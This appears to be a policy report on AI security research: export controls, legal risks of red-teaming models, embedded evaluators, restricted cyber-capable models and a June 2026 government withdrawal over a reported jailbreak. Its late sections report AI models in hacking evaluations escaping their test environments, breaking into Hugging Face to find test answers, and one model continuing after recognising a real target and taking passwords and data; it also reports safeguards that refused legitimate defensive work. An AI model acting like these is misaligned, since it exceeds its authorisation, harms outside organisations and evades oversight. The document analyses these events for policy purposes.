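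There is much less evidence that the controls restrained spyware. Hinck reported in January 2018 that revelations of European companies selling surveillance tools to Middle Eastern dictators had continued, although the EU had controlled intrusion software since 2015. This shows that the controls did not end the trade, but not how many sales they prevented. A licence requirement lets a government refuse a sale, but a government that wants the sale can approve it. Anderson and the human rights groups had acknowledged that export controls were "not a panacea", partly because companies outside the Wassenaar countries could still sell. They still thought the controls worthwhile because companies in member countries made some of the most sophisticated products.

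### AI models that write exploits

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that the members updated their control lists in December 2025. As of August 2026, the text of the American exception had not changed since May 2022. Neither the exception nor the 2017 wording mentions AI, so exporters have to apply rules about conventional software to models that can find flaws and write exploits.

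In 2014, Bratus and colleagues warned that the controls would cover automatic exploit generation, in which a program finds a flaw and writes an exploit to prove that the flaw matters. Defenders use the results to decide what to fix first. AI models now do similar work, and the controls still cover software "specially designed or modified" to generate intrusion software, but not the exploits themselves.

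As with the British ban on image generators, a general-purpose model probably falls outside the control, but one fine-tuned to write exploits may be covered. *Regulating transfers of AI algorithms, training data and models*, from the Swedish arms and conflict institute SIPRI, explains that states interpret "specially designed" differently and that many are unsure how to apply their controls to AI. Software in the public domain is generally exempt. A laboratory might therefore be free to publish its exploit-writing model but need to check the export rules before sending it privately to a colleague in China, much as the Boston researcher could publish a note but not email it.

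Most people use the strongest models over the internet without receiving a copy. The bureau's answer about testing software suggests that this use is not an export if the model runs on an American server. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions from 2009 to 2014 that treated remote access to cloud software the same way. The Commerce Department departed from that position in June 2026 when it restricted two of Anthropic's models, but it relied on legal powers other than the intrusion software controls.

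## Laws and company terms that restrict probing AI systems

The strongest AI models mostly run on their developers' servers, so an outsider who wants to test one has to open an account. A safety test often means getting the model to do something it should refuse, and that usually breaks the terms the account holder agreed to. It may also raise questions under hacking and copyright law. Even an evaluator who commits no crime can lose the account needed to continue testing.

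### Three ways to break the rules

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond the authorisation given. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and a computer's owner can sue. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that an AI company could sue researchers for using a model in ways the company did not intend, although the legal analysis is complicated. When OpenAI asked a court to dismiss the *New York Times* copyright lawsuit, it alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

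In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorisation under federal hacking law when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse access they already have. An evaluator who asks a chatbot forbidden questions through an ordinary account therefore has a good defence against a hacking claim, but an evaluator who exploits a flaw to read other customers' conversations does not.

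Copyright law is the second risk. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) bans bypassing digital locks. A developer could argue that its model's safeguards are such locks and sue anyone who gets past them. Bypassing a lock wilfully and for profit can also be a crime.

The third risk comes from the company's terms of service, which usually incorporate a usage policy listing what customers may not ask for. The company can enforce these terms without going to court by closing the customer's account. The table shows roughly how the three risks apply to different tests.

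| What the evaluator does | Hacking law | Copyright law | Company terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuades a chatbot to give forbidden answers, using their own account | Weak claim | Unsettled | Usually a breach |
| Opens a new account after the company bans them | Stronger claim, because the company has withdrawn permission | Unsettled | Breach |
| Uses a flaw to read other customers' conversations | Strong claim | Possible claim | Breach |
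| Tests downloaded weights on their own computer | No claim | Usually no lock to bypass | Depends on the licence |

The last row helps explain why so much independent research has used Meta's Llama models. Researchers can download the weights and attack the model without needing an account that a company could suspend. But the results may not apply to a commercial chatbot, which has additional filters around the model and far more users.

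### What researchers reported in 2024

Longpre and 22 co-authors, most of them academics who test AI systems, compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Several of these companies ran bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and some offered safe harbours. But the safe harbours mostly covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into someone's account, and usually did not protect researchers who got a model to produce hate speech or abusive images. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, even though the researcher's report might embarrass them.

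"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. It omits most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, but it describes the case of an artist who showed that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist without warning or explanation. The artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions and had difficulty opening new accounts because the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses. In its terms, Midjourney warned customers who knowingly infringed copyright that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

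Besides suspensions, Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers waited to see what happened to others before starting their own work. Researchers also had an incentive to choose milder tests, such as attacks that produced text rather than disturbing images. Some shared their findings only with close contacts because they did not know what they could safely publish, so others could not repeat the work or fix the problem.

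These accounts come from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. The authors acknowledge that the sample leaves out people who avoided testing altogether because of the risk, so it may understate the chilling effect. But the authors were also campaigning for a change that would benefit them, and one of them, Reid Southen, was the artist in the Midjourney case. The accounts are convincing evidence that companies suspended honest researchers, but they can't establish how often this happened.

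### A promise not to sue and a promise not to suspend

The group asked companies to make two commitments. One was a legal safe harbour, in which a company would promise not to sue anyone who researched its systems in good faith. It would treat the research as authorised under the CFAA, make no claim under section 1201, and waive any of its terms that forbade the work. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users, leave other people's data alone and usually keep the details confidential for an agreed period, often 90 days. The company would not have the final say on whether someone had acted in good faith.

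A company's promise not to sue researchers would have to cover every kind of output that its usage policy forbids, because a safe harbour limited to security flaws would miss most AI safety research. The promise could not prevent criminal prosecution, so it would not protect someone who tested whether an image model could produce CSAM.

A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. An AI company could let universities or nonprofits choose which researchers may run tests, and give each institution its own access keys and responsibility for any misuse. Meta similarly shared social media data with academics through the University of Michigan. A company unwilling to let others choose the researchers could instead offer a transparent appeal and restore accounts it had wrongly suspended.

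Longpre and colleagues answer the common worry that malicious users will pose as researchers by saying that a safe harbour protects only people who can later show that they followed the rules. This works well for a promise not to sue, since the threat of a lawsuit from an AI company deters few criminals anyway. It works less well for a promise not to suspend accounts, because once a model has given someone instructions for a weapon, a later finding of bad faith does not take them back. For the most dangerous subjects, it is therefore easier to justify requiring researchers to get approval in advance than relying on appeals after a suspension.

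Approval by universities has its own weaknesses. The authors note that a company might choose only a few partners and leave out its critics. A university that has to answer for misuse may also refuse to sponsor the riskiest tests, even when those are the most useful.

### What companies and states offer now

In response to an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the exact scope remained unclear. Few other companies followed quickly. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief based on the same study, concluded that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators.

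HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, now has a ready-made safe harbour statement that companies can adopt for good-faith AI research. It covers work meant to make an AI system or its users safer. Conduct such as withholding findings until the company pays, or copying a system to build a competitor, does not count as good faith. The statement applies only to the systems of the company that adopts it, which is a serious limitation because many AI products run on another company's model. If a shop adopts the statement for its customer service chatbot, the shop promises not to sue a good-faith researcher who attacks the chatbot, but the developer of the underlying model has made no such promise.

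Some companies give researchers deeper access instead of legal protection. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Supporting External Safety Research* recorded that DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI had published the weights of their most advanced models. OpenAI let the public fine-tune some models through its servers, and Anthropic had given one outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, employee-level access. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its work with external testers. Companies can earn such credit by inviting testers, regardless of how they treat people who test without an invitation.

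*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), a disclose.io post, examines ten new AI measures in seven states, four of them already law. The measures require large developers to assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They create no new offences for researchers, but none contains a safe harbour to protect them. The post argues, by inference rather than observation, that a duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks gives developers another reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking, including requests from honest testers.

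Connecticut's law has the best wording of the ten because it defines a cyberattack as unauthorised access that does damage. A tester working with the owner's permission is therefore not carrying out a cyberattack. But the law doesn't require an AI company to help that tester, and it doesn't protect an evaluator who probes the company's own model without permission.

### The Justice Department's good-faith policy

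In 2022, the US Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the findings primarily to promote security or safety.

An evaluator who uses a test account to trick an AI agent into revealing a customer's passwords, then reports the problem to the developer, fits this test well. It is less clear whether the policy covers someone who measures how often a chatbot gives racist answers, because bias is not obviously a security flaw. Someone who probes a model to collect evidence for a copyright lawsuit almost certainly falls outside it. Longpre and colleagues had to widen the department's definition to cover AI safety research in general.

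A later administration could withdraw this non-prosecution policy and, in principle, charge people for tests done while it was in force. The policy does not bind state prosecutors, who have their own hacking laws, or companies that want to sue. A lawsuit or a closed account is probably a more realistic danger for an AI evaluator than prosecution, and the department cannot prevent either. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) criticize Congress for encouraging companies to protect security research without doing the same for AI safety research.

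### The refused copyright exemption

Researchers also asked the government to remove the copyright risk through one of the exemptions from section 1201 that it grants every three years. In 2023, Jonathan Weiss petitioned the Copyright Office to let researchers investigate bias in generative AI. By the time the office ruled, the proposal had expanded to cover "trustworthiness" research on AI systems more generally.

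The Copyright Office refused the proposed exemption for AI security research in October 2024, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The U.S. Copyright Office (2024) requires supporters of an exemption to show by a preponderance of the evidence that it meets the legal conditions, including that section 1201 itself causes the harm. Shira Perlmutter, who headed the office, accepted that trustworthy AI mattered but found that the researchers' problems came from "third-party control of online platforms", according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. She suggested that Congress or another agency might be better placed to act. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, disagreed and supported an exemption modelled on the existing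 one for security research.

Perlmutter was right about the main problem. An exemption from section 1201 would not restore a researcher's account if Midjourney suspended the researcher for breaking its terms. But the refusal left open whether getting past a model's safeguards counts as bypassing a digital lock under that section, so a cautious university lawyer still has to consider the risk. An exemption would have removed that risk with little harm to anyone's copyright.

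The U.S. Copyright Office has begun its next round of exemptions. According to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), petitions were due by 24 August 2026, and the office has grouped the new proposals into ten classes. It is unclear from the overview whether any of them concerns AI research. Supporters have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence, and opponents have until 22 February 2027. Any exemptions granted will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The office intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, so the security research exemption should continue. That exemption will help AI evaluators whose work involves an ordinary security flaw, but not those who study bias or harmful answers.

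### Hacking laws in Britain and Germany

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to computers a crime even if the person wanted to help. In December 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a statutory defence for researchers who find and report flaws, according to Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* (2025). Opposition MPs withdrew two proposals for reviews of the Act in February 2026 after ministers assured them about the government's plans, according to CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as CMA Amendments withdrawn at Committee Stage from CSR Bill*. In May, the government included the reform in its planned National Security Bill.

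The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* cites people briefed on the plans, who described a very narrow legal defence. It would cover only the scanning of internet-connected systems, and researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw. They could not check whether the flaw was real, although owners routinely ask for proof before fixing anything. Only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council would qualify, and they would have to carry out the tests personally. About 300 people, or 0.4% of the workforce, hold that accreditation.

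The defence would be almost useless for red teaming an AI model, because a tester has to attack the model to find out whether its safeguards work. It is also unclear whether someone who directs an AI agent to do the scanning would be testing "personally". The government reportedly fears that a broader defence would give criminals legal cover. That is a fair concern about letting people break into systems uninvited, but it does not justify making an accredited researcher stop before confirming a flaw. The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal, and in June MPs debated another clause that would require a review of the Act, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

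German law also restricts tools. Section 202c of the Criminal Code makes it an offence to prepare a hacking crime by making, obtaining or supplying a program whose purpose is to commit one. The Federal Constitutional Court held in 2009 that this covers programs whose makers intended them for crime, but not dual-use tools, so a red team's software for generating attacks on chatbots should fall outside the offence. Uninvited access to someone else's system is a separate offence. In November 2024, the Justice Ministry proposed excusing people who do this to find and report a flaw, but the governing coalition collapsed within days, before parliament could vote on the proposal. British companies nevertheless told The Record that they regard Germany as less restrictive than Britain, and industry bodies said some firms already send sensitive research through countries with clearer laws.

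The best-known survey on fear of prosecution covers conventional security in Britain. In 2020, the CyberUp Campaign found that 80% of security professionals worried about being prosecuted for doing their jobs, according to Computer Weekly. The campaign was set up to change the Computer Misuse Act, and its figure doesn't show how many people abandoned projects because of that worry. No comparable survey shows how many AI evaluators have dropped tests or hidden results, so the informal accounts from 2024 remain the most direct evidence.

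### Evaluators invited inside

An invitation from the company removes most of these risks, because the company authorises the work, and it allows tests that no outsider could otherwise run. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that checking a finished model shortly before release misses dangers that arise earlier, during training or internal use. Some dangers also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model. Apollo tests whether AI models deceive their developers, so it has an interest in companies accepting this argument. But a customer account cannot reveal how a company monitors the AI agents its own staff use.

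METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tried a version of this in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. Readers still have to trust METR on this, but they know that someone outside the companies saw what they removed.

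In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The following month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to remove certain sensitive details.

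OpenAI followed in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, the four organisations named in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will look for signs that models try to subvert OpenAI's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail about the conditions. The nonprofit will review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation, and describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

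| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Agreed parts of training, evaluation and internal use | A handful of models and selected evaluations |
| Publication | Anthropic can require some redactions | Public reports, with the right to explain the limits of the work | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |

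The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most troubling of these conditions. Apollo's main argument for working inside a company is that some of the worst risks appear before release, yet if Transluce finds one in an unreleased model, it cannot tell the public. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report, which could lead to a fix, but outsiders could not judge whether the committee acted.

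OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. In return, Transluce has negotiated some useful protections. It accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. It will also report which requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions, so readers should at least learn if OpenAI withholds something important. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's.

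A more basic criticism of Anthropic's arrangement is that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges (2026) argues this in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, in reply to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. The comparison with banks is weak, because a bank cannot legally remove its supervisors, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access and would suffer only bad publicity. But Gyges wrote before the October announcement, and METR's right to publish without a veto makes it harder for Anthropic to hide a serious disagreement.

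Embedded teams are much better placed than outsiders to examine training and internal safeguards, but they are less likely to investigate questions the host company wants to avoid. Midjourney, for example, had little reason to invite anyone to show that its product copied films, and an artist with an ordinary account discovered the copying. Independent researchers have also found that some safeguards fail when users write in less common languages, which a small team with a fixed assignment could easily overlook. Transluce itself says that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public oversight, and it supports wider access for other researchers. But companies' terms of service still let them suspend those researchers for the same kind of test they invite others to run.

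## Restricted AI hacking models and access for defenders

AI companies also restrict how customers may use models on other people's software. By 2026 the strongest models could find security flaws and write working exploits. A defender who wants to repair a program makes much the same request as a criminal who wants to break into it, so the companies now offer trusted access to vetted users.

People in the security industry disagree about how well a model can distinguish defensive from offensive use. According to *Policy Pulse*, Katie Moussouris, who advised the American negotiators on the Wassenaar text, argues that asking an AI to "fix this code" is fundamentally defensive and that nobody can cleanly isolate it. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), Josh Kamdjou, who runs the email security company Sublime Security, sees a large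 gap between understanding a flaw and using it in a successful attack. Companies can apply this distinction by having a model write repairs but refuse to write exploits. But a repair also shows where the flaw was, which is much of what an attacker needs.

### One model in two versions

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release, to a small group of organisations through a programme named Project Glasswing. On 9 June it launched two successors, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for approved organisations. *Behold Mythos!* describes them as identical apart from Fable's safeguards. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), these safeguards stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology.

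According to legost.in's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, when a request to Fable 5 touches one of these subjects, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, may answer instead, and the user is supposed to be told. A defender whose request triggers the safeguards by mistake may therefore still get help, but from Opus 4.8 rather than the model they chose.

Anthropic kept this arrangement for the current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November. Its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, invites organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for access to Mythos. An individual who looks for security flaws without an employer or client has no obvious way to get access.

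Anthropic has acknowledged that the safeguards catch honest users. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that many people had complained that the safeguards were "overly broad". It has since reduced the number of harmless biology requests that Fable 5 blocks, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2* product page.

### OpenAI's checks on the user

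OpenAI relies more on verifying users and less on limiting the model, as Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) explains. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. In April it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer defensive requests from vetted users, and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

Individuals apply for access through ChatGPT and companies through OpenAI's sales staff, according to TestingCatalog. OpenAI at first reserved the most permissive tier for vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. For a related scheme called Daybreak, OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* asks for extra identification and details of the applicant's professional work. OpenAI does not expect these checks to stop all misuse and combines them with other safeguards.

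OpenAI says that approval reduces the number of requests its classifiers block, but that members still may not steal data, create or deploy malware, or run destructive or unauthorised tests. Most penetration testers can work within those rules. But a tester hired by a bank to imitate a particular gang might want a harmless copy of the gang's malware, and the rule against creating malware doesn't obviously allow that.

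OpenAI says it also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to test the model's abilities and safeguards. Such testing is a useful check on the company's own view of the risk. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish how many applicants it rejects, how long vetting takes or how often its safeguards block legitimate security work. Without those figures, outsiders have to judge the programmes largely from complaints and incidents.

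### The withdrawal of June 2026

Three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government made it withdraw them. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a particular company needs an export licence for a particular item. Mayer Brown explains that Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, the company switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, presumably because it could not quickly check each user's nationality.

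The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials believed someone had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The company said the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a specific body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known flaws, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the warning apparently came from Amazon.

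The government's argument was stronger than this example suggests, because Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone who fully defeats Fable's safeguards gets roughly the same access as the organisations Anthropic has vetted. Testers had spent thousands of hours on those safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, but Anthropic thought somebody would probably find one eventually. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) describes officials' concern that military intelligence services in China or Russia could misuse advanced models.

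That argument supports restricting Fable, but it is a much weaker reason for taking Mythos away from American organisations that Anthropic had already approved, because they did not need a jailbreak. The Commerce Department partly accepted this on 26 June, when Secretary Howard Lutnick let about 100 US organisations that run or protect critical infrastructure use Mythos again. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June.

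| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Organisations approved by Anthropic |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | About 100 US organisations approved by the government |
| 1 July | The public | Organisations approved by Anthropic |

Officials did not publish the list of 100 organisations or the technical standard that Anthropic had failed to meet, and *Policy Pulse* found no way to appeal. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. In 2015, by contrast, the bureau asked for comments before acting on intrusion software.

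According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic added more safeguards. The added safeguards may have made the jailbreak harder, but if the technique really was a request to fix code, they may also block some people who want their code fixed.

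The government still influences who gets new models. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed in late June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. In August the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for the most advanced models but did not publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, and Lawfare published a similar analysis in October. A security firm that wants early access may therefore have to satisfy officials as well as the AI company, under unpublished criteria.

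### What defenders lost in those weeks

Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government that many companies had been using Mythos to find flaws and test new ways to defend their systems. The withdrawal interrupted that work while security chiefs expected attackers to catch up soon. More than 100 executives and security experts, including people at Adobe, Zoom and Google, wrote to the government that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders".

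The order hurt defenders abroad most. SoftwareSeni, a software company, reports in *Inside Project Glasswing and the Geopolitical Fight Over Mythos 5 Access* that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access to Mythos 11 days after getting it. The Next Web reports that European officials had sought access for months before Anthropic agreed. The partial reprieve of 26 June did not help them because it covered only American organisations. Gloster pointed out that under the original order, even an American company would have struggled to use the models if its security team included foreign citizens.

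Nobody has counted the repairs that the withdrawal delayed, but the letter's own argument suggests that the loss was limited. According to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, the signatories told the government that other models had similar abilities. If so, defenders could have switched to one of those, or to Anthropic's older models, which the order did not affect. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that Zack Korman, co-founder of the AI security company Embroidery, said that the letter's statements "contradict each other" and that most defenders could not have used Mythos anyway. The stronger complaint is about reliability, because a hospital can't build its defences around a model that may be withdrawn on a Friday evening.

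### A victim refused help during an attack

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, discovered in July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. To reconstruct the attack, its staff first asked leading commercial models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

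The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the analysis then took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data and the stolen passwords from leaving the company. This would not have been possible with Fable 5, because Anthropic keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days to study jailbreaks.

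This is the best-documented case of a company's restrictions blocking defensive work, because Hugging Face recorded what it tried, what failed and what it did instead. Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose a model they can run themselves and test it before an attack. It did not ask for weaker safeguards on commercial models.

Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, argued that no leading AI company offered legitimate incident responders a verified way past the safeguards, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. However, OpenAI's trusted access programme was already five months old, so a vetted route existed for some defensive work. Hugging Face joined it only after the attack, and it is unclear whether membership would have unblocked this analysis. A company that finds an intruder at the weekend cannot wait for its application to be approved. The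 SANS Institute, which trains security staff, likewise advises that "an exception process is not a fallback".

Nvidia responded by launching the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 40 organisations that promise to develop open tools for defence. Platformer regards it mostly as a lobbying effort against limits on open models. Nvidia's commercial interest doesn't make the complaint wrong. However, intruders can download the same model that helped Hugging Face without anyone checking their identity.

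### Safety tests that attacked real organisations

On 21 July, five days after Hugging Face described the attack, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried it out. They were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The company was internally evaluating how well they could hack, and had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests because evaluators learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to attack. According to OpenAI (2026), the models got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

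The models also got into accounts on four other online services. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's later technical report, a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June. The staff on duty underestimated the alert and decided that they did not need to stop the evaluation.

Anthropic then reviewed its records of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations in total. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, a firm that ran the test environment. Both companies thought the environment was sealed, and Anthropic told the models so. The models therefore treated the real computers they found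 as part of the exercise.

Three different models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that the targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and continued. It obtained passwords and several hundred rows of data.
- Mythos 5 considered the possibility, then reasoned its way back to believing that it was in a simulation. Fifteen outside systems ran harmful software that it had published.
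- An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

Anthropic is cautiously encouraged by the third case because it involved the newest model, but acknowledges that three incidents in three different tests can't establish a trend. The rarity of the failures is also less reassuring because the earliest occurred in April and nobody noticed it until late July. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the time of its disclosure had not detected the intrusions either.

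These incidents are the strongest evidence against generous exemptions for defensive research. The testers were the developers themselves, not impostors who had slipped through vetting, and their purpose was legitimate, since a company has to measure a model's hacking ability before it can decide what safeguards to add. An exemption based only on who the testers were and what they intended would have covered both companies and would not have prevented the break-ins into outsiders' systems.

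The evidence is much less relevant to the work Hugging Face wanted to do. An investigator who asks a model to read a log does not need to let it act unsupervised, and a maintainer who asks for a repair can inspect the code before using it. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, had given their models an open-ended instruction to break into something, with the usual safeguards off. It would make sense to require sealed environments and live monitoring for tests like these, and to ask less of people who use a model to read and repair code. Anthropic's own list of failures supports this, because neither company had checked every route to the internet before starting, and nobody was watching the test logs as the models worked.

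### Whether EU law reaches the tests

Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the European Commission began talks with OpenAI and Anthropic in July. On 2 August, the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for the most powerful models, whose developers must assess and reduce the risks they pose. Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. In its first requests to leading developers, the AI Office asked about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

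Some lawyers argue that the Act's exclusion for research and pre-release testing puts the incidents outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, a provision meant to protect research would also protect a laboratory whose research escaped. But *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

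The Commission has at least two ways to answer the lawyers, because the exclusion does not cover real-world testing or models that have been released. These tests reached real companies' computers, although neither developer intended that. OpenAI had also announced the limited release of GPT-5.6 before the attack on Hugging Face, so it may be hard to treat every model involved as unreleased. The prototype and Anthropic's internal research model fit the exclusion better.

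As of 6 December 2026, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. It could open formal proceedings that month or in January, and fines can reach 3% of a company's annual sales. A finding against the companies would not necessarily obstruct defensive research, since the Commission could penalise poor containment without forbidding anyone to measure hacking ability. A ruling that the exclusion covers everything a laboratory calls a test would give developers less reason to improve containment.

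### Who benefits from a restricted release

The argument for restricting these models is that it gives defenders a head start. Anthropic's approved partners had Mythos Preview for about two months before the public got Fable, and could look for flaws in important software while few outsiders had a comparable tool. By 2 June, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to *Policy Pulse*. When a partner repairs widely used software, many people outside the programme also benefit, because they receive the update without needing access to the model.

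This is an impressive result, but the figure counts all the flaws found, whether or not they have been fixed. Somebody still has to confirm each one, write a repair and persuade users to install it. Until then, the list of flaws is dangerous, because anyone who stole it would know where to attack. The figure also does not show how many of the flaws criminals would have discovered in those two months, so we cannot use it to measure the head start.

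Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, covering power, water, healthcare and communications. That still leaves out nearly everyone who maintains software. Suppose a volunteer in Brazil maintains a small open-source program that hospitals use. A Glasswing partner might report a flaw in it, but the volunteer would have to write the repair without Mythos. They could apply to OpenAI as an individual or use Fable, but Fable's safeguards might block the request, and under the June order they would have lost access to it.

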